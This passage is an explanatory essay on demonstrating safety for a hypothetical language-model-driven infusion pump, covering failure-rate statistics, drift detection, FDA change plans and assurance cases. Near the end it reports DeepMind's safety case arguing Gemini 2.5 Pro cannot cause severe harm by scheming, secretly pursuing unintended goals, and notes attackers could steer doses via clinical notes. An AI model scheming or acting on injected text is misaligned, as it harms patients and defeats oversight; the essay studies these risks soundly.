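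5. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than the authority's figure.

RoMA's published results are encouraging for modest failure rates. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, but two estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when scores fail this test, and suggest looking for a narrower range of inputs where the normal distribution fits. Their main example, an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, demonstrates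 the procedure but includes no measured failure rate.

The method cannot support a limit of 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a feasible sample has almost no data to check the curve's shape.

The margin for sampling error also causes a problem, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α)/(2*m*²) samples for a margin *m* and a confidence of 1 − α. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A margin of 1 percentage point requires only about 23,000, so the procedure could reasonably certify a failure rate of a few percent.

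### Four ways the statistics can fail for language models

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. The same model could therefore have a different failure rate in a hospital that formats its blood pressure readings differently from the test data.

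Tests also have to be independent. The 833 hours of version B's trial might come from 12 patients who each received the drug for about three days. If the model handles some kinds of patient badly and the rest well, the trial is closer to 12 tests than to 10,000. The rule of three then shows only that the model fails fewer than one patient in four. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when the earlier evidence is weak, further successes can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This can happen because an inadequate system can also produce a long run of successes if its tests mostly repeat one another.

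A failure rate measured in testing does not predict how often a system will fail under deliberate attack. A failure that random inputs trigger once in a billion times will happen every time an attacker enters the input that causes it. Version B receives only numbers from a sensor, which limits the opportunity for attack. If the makers also let the model read clinical notes, anyone able to write a note could try to influence the dose. RoMA's certificates exclude deliberate attacks for this reason, and a failure rate for a system exposed to such attacks should state the same exclusion.

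Developers who use test results to improve a system need fresh cases for the final test. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 3,000 cases and release one that passes them all. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of passing. If all 20 prompts have that failure rate and fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

Repairs cause a similar problem. After fixing a fault, a developer may want to discard the earlier failure and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. In their example with equally likely failure rates, one failure raises the number of uses required from 4,602 to 9,229.

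### What survives a change of model, prompt or patients

A measured failure rate belongs to one configuration in one operating domain. Pan and colleagues say that such evidence expires when the model, the tools or the documents it consults change, and that engineers should retest every affected part. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose recording which claims depend on which evidence, so that software can highlight what a change may have invalidated. For the two pumps, such a record might look like this:

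| Change | Measured failure rates | Evidence about the verifier and specification |
|---|---|---|
| New model in version A | None needed for the model | Still applies; the checker examines the new code |
| New model or prompt in version B | Measure again | The monitor's proof still applies, but its false acceptance rate does not |
| New type of patient | Measure again | Proofs still apply, but clinicians must review whether the rules suit these patients |
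| New rule in the monitor | Measure again | Prove the code again and review the rule |

The false acceptance rate in the second row can change because it depends on the model's mistakes as well as on the monitor.

How much of the old record the makers can reuse depends on how sure the assessors are that the new model is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car that had already driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessors are certain it is no worse, 19 million if they are 99 percent sure, and about 170 million if they are 80 percent sure. The last figure is more than twice the requirement for the original car, because the original had the benefit of a strong prior belief in its design, while the new version has only a comparison with the old.

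A manufacturer could hardly use a better average score to be 99 percent sure that a new language model is no worse for patients who are collapsing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that existing rules, including FDA regulation, don't specify how much weight to give a "no worse than before" judgement once new evidence arrives.

### Detecting drift and releasing in stages

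Sometimes the change comes without warning, as when a supplier updates a model that it hosts or a hospital begins to admit sicker patients. *Drift detection* compares recent behaviour with a baseline. If version B's monitor normally rejects 10 percent of proposals, it should reject about 100 in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. An alarm set at 130 rejections would rarely sound by chance. A hospital with 100 pumps makes more than 1,000 proposals an hour, so it would notice a doubling of the rejection rate almost at once. Sequential methods add up small excesses over time and can detect a slight but lasting shift. Pan and colleagues warn that successive records depend on one another, so alarms designed for independent data may be unreliable.

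This works only for frequent events. If the rate of dangerous failures rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, 100 pumps would take over a year on average to produce one. The rejection rate is an imperfect substitute, because a new model that makes subtler mistakes could cause fewer rejections and more harm. The hospital should therefore have clinicians review a sample of the accepted pump rates as well, and the makers should prevent the supplier from changing the model without notice.

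*Staged release* limits the number of people exposed while doubt is greatest. Strigini (2025) illustrates this doubt with newly certified aircraft. Suppose 90 percent of designs have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10 percent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who doesn't know which kind of design they are flying on faces a risk of about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, want risk assessments to include this possibility explicitly, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose original assessment was badly wrong.

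An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), proposed expanding use as evidence accumulates. A simple version for the pump starts with 90 percent confidence that its failure rate is practically zero. The first stage then has at least a 90 percent chance of passing without a failure. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, each later stage that doubles the total hours has at least a 97 percent chance if every earlier stage passed. Starting from 10,000 closely supervised hours, 12 doublings would bring the total past 30 million. A failure at any stage should stop the expansion.

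### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes along with the device itself. It does this through a *predetermined change control plan*, which has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results each must achieve
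- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need one, and the plan can't be used to give the device a new intended use.

For version B, the plan might allow a newer model from the same supplier. The protocol could require 30,000 fresh decisions without a dangerous failure, separate results for each type of patient, and a staged release with a way to restore the old model. This would make updates faster and more disciplined. But 30,000 decisions can only support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 10⁻⁴ per decision, or one failure in 800 hours, so the system would still need a strong monitor and fallback even if the plan were approved in advance.

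### Rates within reach

Supporters of measurement can reply that the classic arguments concern extreme targets, and that many useful targets are modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the reliability people can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

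Designers can also build a system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. Draft UK guidance for nuclear power from 1991 assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. A language model with a sound monitor and a good fallback may need only a moderately low failure rate, which its makers can test.

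Use in service adds much more evidence than any trial. These figures follow from the rule of three, with independent trials and no failures:

| Rate to show | Evidence needed | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per decision | 3,000 decisions | About 50 hours of clinicians' time, at a minute each |
| 10⁻⁴ per decision | 30,000 decisions | About 500 hours of clinicians' time |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 100 pumps for four months |
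| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 1,000 pumps for over three years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 10,000 pumps for 34 years |

Before release, the makers of version B can realistically show a failure rate of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per decision, and perhaps 10⁻⁵ per hour with a large supervised trial. Showing 10⁻⁷ requires a large fleet in service, and no practical amount of testing on patients can show 10⁻⁹.

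Service records help only if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies monitors that either allow a vehicle's planned action or intervene. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. Assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

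The fleet also has to stay the same while the hours accumulate. If the makers replaced version B's model every six months, 1,000 pumps would collect about 4.4 million hours with each model. Even with no failures, those hours could only show that the rate is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is seven times the limit, and the makers would by then be replacing that model.

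## A safety argument for one system, worked through

No single kind of evidence can justify using version B on a ward. Practical amounts of testing can't demonstrate the failure rates that safety requires, and a proof covers only the monitor's rules. An *assurance case*, or safety case, combines different kinds of evidence in one argument that other people can check. The FDA describes its three elements as a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as test data, analysis or expert opinion, and an *argument* for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence.

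A *defeater* is a reason why part of the case might fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes rebutting a claim from undercutting it. Suppose the claim is that version B's monitor enforces the dose ceiling, and the evidence is a machine-checked proof. A log that shows an accepted rate above the ceiling would *rebut* the claim. Finding that the proof covered last year's code would *undercut* the claim, because the monitor might still enforce the ceiling but the proof would not show that it does.

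Engineers often draw these arguments in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), with claims in rectangles, argument strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Other boxes define the terms, and dotted arrows mark challenges. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, asks authors to search systematically for defeaters and record what they find. They may also write a *counter-case*, an argument that the system is not safe. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists several standards that promote assurance cases, including UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products.

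### The top claim

A case for version B might begin like this. Every figure in it, and in the calculations that follow, is illustrative.

```
CLAIM     Version B is acceptably safe for adults in intensive
          care who are receiving this one drug.

CONTEXT   "Version B" means the pump, sensor, monitor, fallback, model,
          prompt and server, in the versions on the design list.
          "Acceptably safe" means fewer than 10^-6 dangerous acceptances
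          and fewer than 10^-6 harmful refusals per hour.

STRATEGY  Argue over each thing that has to go right:
          1  The dose limits are right.
          2  The monitor enforces them.
          3  The sensor readings and patient data are right.
          4  The fallback is safe.
          5  A decision comes in time.
          6  The makers control changes.
```

The makers would have to justify the limit of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times looser than the 10⁻⁷ used for comparison so far. They might do this by showing that the pump's next decision corrects nine in ten dangerous rates before they injure anyone.

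*A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) is the closest published precedent, though it covers a pain-relief pump without a language model. A controller reads the patient's blood oxygen and regularly sends the pump a "ticket" that permits it to infuse for a limited time. If the network fails, the ticket expires and the pump stops. The top claim is that the pump is at least as safe against overdose with the controller as without it. The controller can stop the pump but cannot make it deliver more, so a wrong ticket causes no overdose that the pump alone would have prevented.

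Version B's makers can't use this argument, because their model can raise the rate. They also have to consider underdoses, which the claim about the pain-relief pump leaves out.

### How often a dangerous rate would get through

Suppose the model makes ten proposals an hour, slightly fewer than version B's twelve, to keep the arithmetic simple. One percent of them would harm the patient, and the monitor misses one harmful proposal in 1,000. Then

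dangerous acceptances per hour = 10 · 0.01 · 0.001 = 10⁻⁴.

One pump would accept a dangerous rate about once every 14 months of continuous use. In a hospital with 100 pumps, this would happen about every four days.

To reach 10⁻⁶ with the same model, the monitor may miss only one harmful proposal in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would require the monitor to catch about 300,000 harmful proposals without missing any. The model would have to make 30 million proposals to produce that many harmful ones.

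Those harmful proposals must also be mistakes the model itself made, on the same mix of patients the pump will treat. Suppose the monitor misses one in 100,000 harmful proposals for stable patients but one in 1,000 for collapsing patients, who account for half of the harmful proposals. The overall miss rate is then about one in 2,000, and a test on stable patients alone would understate it by a factor of 50.

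A proof that the monitor rejects every proposal that breaks a rule could replace most of this testing. It wouldn't cover harmful proposals that obey the rules, and to meet the target these must make up fewer than one in 100,000 of all harmful proposals. Version B's two original rules ignore blood pressure, so they would probably allow far more. The makers would need to add the switching condition, under which the monitor accepts a rate only if the fallback could still keep the patient safe afterwards. An accepted rate could then do harm only if one of the proof's assumptions is false, such as the accuracy of a sensor reading or the limit on how fast a patient's blood pressure can change. The makers could test that limit against hospital records from ordinary pumps, without involving the language model.

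### What a refusal costs

If the monitor refuses 2 percent of right proposals, each pump has nearly five unnecessary refusals a day:

10 · 24 · 0.02 = 4.8.

On a ward with 20 pumps, that is one every 15 minutes. If the model finds an acceptable alternative nine times in ten, the nurses still get about ten unnecessary calls a day. The alternative may also be worse than the rate the monitor refused. A patient who needs a 50 percent increase might get an increase of only 20 percent.

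The FDA points out that users may ignore warnings that appear too often, so the refusal rate is part of the safety calculation. The 4.8 refusals a day amount to 0.2 an hour. If one in 1,000 harmed a patient because the nurse came too late, harmful refusals would occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, twice the rate of dangerous acceptances before any improvement to the monitor. The rate stays below 10⁻⁶ an hour only if fewer than one refusal in 200,000 harms a patient.

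Whether that is achievable depends on the fallback, and holding the last rate isn't safe for every drug or patient. Stopping is usually safer for an opioid, which is why the pain-relief pump's tickets expire. With insulin, a rate that was right just after a meal could cause dangerously low blood sugar if the pump held it for hours.

With version B's drug, holding the last rate may be a poor choice even for a stable patient. Suppose the pressure dips while nurses turn the patient in bed, the model raises the rate to compensate, and the sensor then slips off. The pump would hold a rate meant for a two-minute dip. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust drug delivery in response to blood pressure. It gives the example of a pump that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a predetermined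 level. For version B, a clinician could set that level for each patient in advance and review it every shift.

### Evidence for the six claims

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Defeater | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dose limits are right | The drug's approved labelling, clinicians' review, and trials of the rules on records of past overdoses and underdoses | Some patients need a faster increase than the rules allow | Intensive-care doctors and pharmacists who did not write the rules |
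| 2. The monitor enforces them | A machine-checked proof, a second proof checker, and tests on the pump's own processor | A rate can reach the motor without passing through the monitor | Verification engineers from outside the development team |
| 3. The sensor readings and patient data are right | Accuracy tests with the sensor controlling the pump, and records from a barcode scanner | A loose sensor reports a believable but wrong pressure | The hospital's equipment engineers and pharmacy |
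| 4. The fallback is safe | Measured nurse response times, records of how fast pressure changes, and staged sensor failures | Frequent alarms have taught nurses to respond slowly | Intensive-care nurses and specialists in human error |
| 5. A decision comes in time | Replays over the hospital's network on many separate days, and a tested ten-second cut-off | One network failure delays every pump at once | The hospital's network engineers |
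| 6. The makers control changes | Fixed versions, retest results, and a change plan that the FDA has authorised | The supplier updates the model without notice | An outside quality auditor, then the FDA |

The model's explanations of its proposals do not count as evidence. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* takes the same position on its insulin system's explanations.

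Claim 3 is harder to support than it looks. According to the FDA, a sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control a pump. A nurse who sees a strange reading can check the patient, but version B would act on it. Zheng and colleagues want such components to report an unknown or degraded status when their signal is poor, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat unreliable output as fact.

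The claims also depend on one another. If a network failure sends all 20 pumps on a ward into the fallback at once, the nurses can't reach every patient within ten minutes. Evidence that the fallback works for one pump at a time is little evidence that it works for a whole ward. The safety case has to treat the network failure as a single event that defeats both claims 4 and 5.

Hawkins gives five ways to answer a defeater. The makers can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in the doubtful part, assign a duty to whoever operates the system, or monitor for the problem in use. If the supplier might update the model without notice, the makers can change the system by running a fixed copy on their own server. If nurses might respond slowly, the hospital has to monitor their response times for as long as it uses the pump.

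Some defeaters show that the argument is missing a claim. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally. Their blood pressure would normally fall and set off an alarm, but version B keeps raising the drug rate, so the pressure stays normal and the alarm stays silent. The six claims about dose limits, the monitor, the sensor, the fallback, timing and change control could all be true, and the patient could still die. The FDA warns that automatic control can hide a patient's decline in this way and recommends showing users how much of the drug the device has delivered, with alarms where necessary. The makers would need a seventh claim, that the nurse can tell when a patient needs more and more of the drug, and perhaps an alarm when the rate has risen by half within an hour.

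Such omissions are easy to make, so the FDA recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the first list covered low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but experience with earlier pumps then showed that some patients were allergic to the materials.

### The same case for version A

Version A needs a much shorter safety case because no model runs during treatment. Claims 4 and 5 don't have to cover a model that answers late or not at all, although the pump still needs ordinary alarms and a safe response to hardware faults. No one has to measure how often the model is wrong, even when the model changes.

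The comparative argument for the pain-relief pump also works here. Version A's contract requires the delivered rate to be no higher than the nurse requested, so the dose-limit code can't cause an overdose that the same pump without it would have avoided. Feng and colleagues point out that caregivers could undermine such an argument, because those who trust the automation may check patients less often or treat them more aggressively. A nurse who expects the dose limit to catch mistakes might enter rates less carefully, so the makers would still have to study how nurses use the pump.

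Claims 1 and 3 are still almost as hard to support as before, because the proof doesn't cover the choice of ceiling or the contents of the bag.

### Published cases for language models

Developers and government researchers have published assurance cases for language models, but mostly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In its 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

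Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise its clear structure and its published tests but find serious gaps:

- The case did not define "severe harm".
- It did not specify whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards, or who would use it within a company of about 185,000 people.
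- It set no date or condition on which it would stop being valid.
- It acknowledged defeaters but neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the first part of the argument. One was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone needing stealth to cause it. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

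These are strong objections to using the case to approve a model, but they may be unfair to Google DeepMind if it intended the case only as research. The reviewers could not tell whether it did, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. One of them, Bloomfield, helped devise the method they used.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this kind of case more generally. Developers tend to build the model first and then argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because they pass tests. It also describes a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

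Both criticisms would apply to version B if its makers wrote the safety case after finishing the pump. By then, replacing a fallback that holds the last rate with a controller that adjusts the dose might require redesigning the pump. If they had written claim 4 at the start, they would have found the problem before building it.

### Confirmation bias

The main criticism of assurance cases, which Nancy Leveson has made in several papers, is that they encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. The people who write them usually work for the manufacturer, and their task is to show that the product is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, which Hawkins quotes, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start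 to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was badly done and that the method can be improved. The same review concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the people who prepared the case had used proper skill and care. Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, while they can still change the design. *Assurance 2.0* requires a search for defeaters as part of the case, and adds counter-cases in which somebody argues the other side. For version B, a counter-case might begin with the refusals, which could harm more patients than the wrong rates do.

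This reply is only partly convincing, because the authors still choose which defeaters to record. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias if it isn't systematic. For example, makers who are proud of their monitor may list many ways its code could fail without asking whether a nurse will come.

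Outside reviewers help if they have time to examine the argument. Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers facing that much material may check the presentation but not the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also tested four language models as reviewers, which found some real problems but also invented some and gave advice too general to be useful. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, a reviewer that resembles version B's own model might overlook the same hazards.

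Evidence from use is harder to dismiss. The FDA compares safety cases with reports of problems from pumps already on the market. Version B's makers could go further by committing, before release, to treat the safety case as invalid after certain findings, such as a single accepted rate above the ceiling or a month in which nurses took longer than ten minutes to answer more than one call in 1,000.
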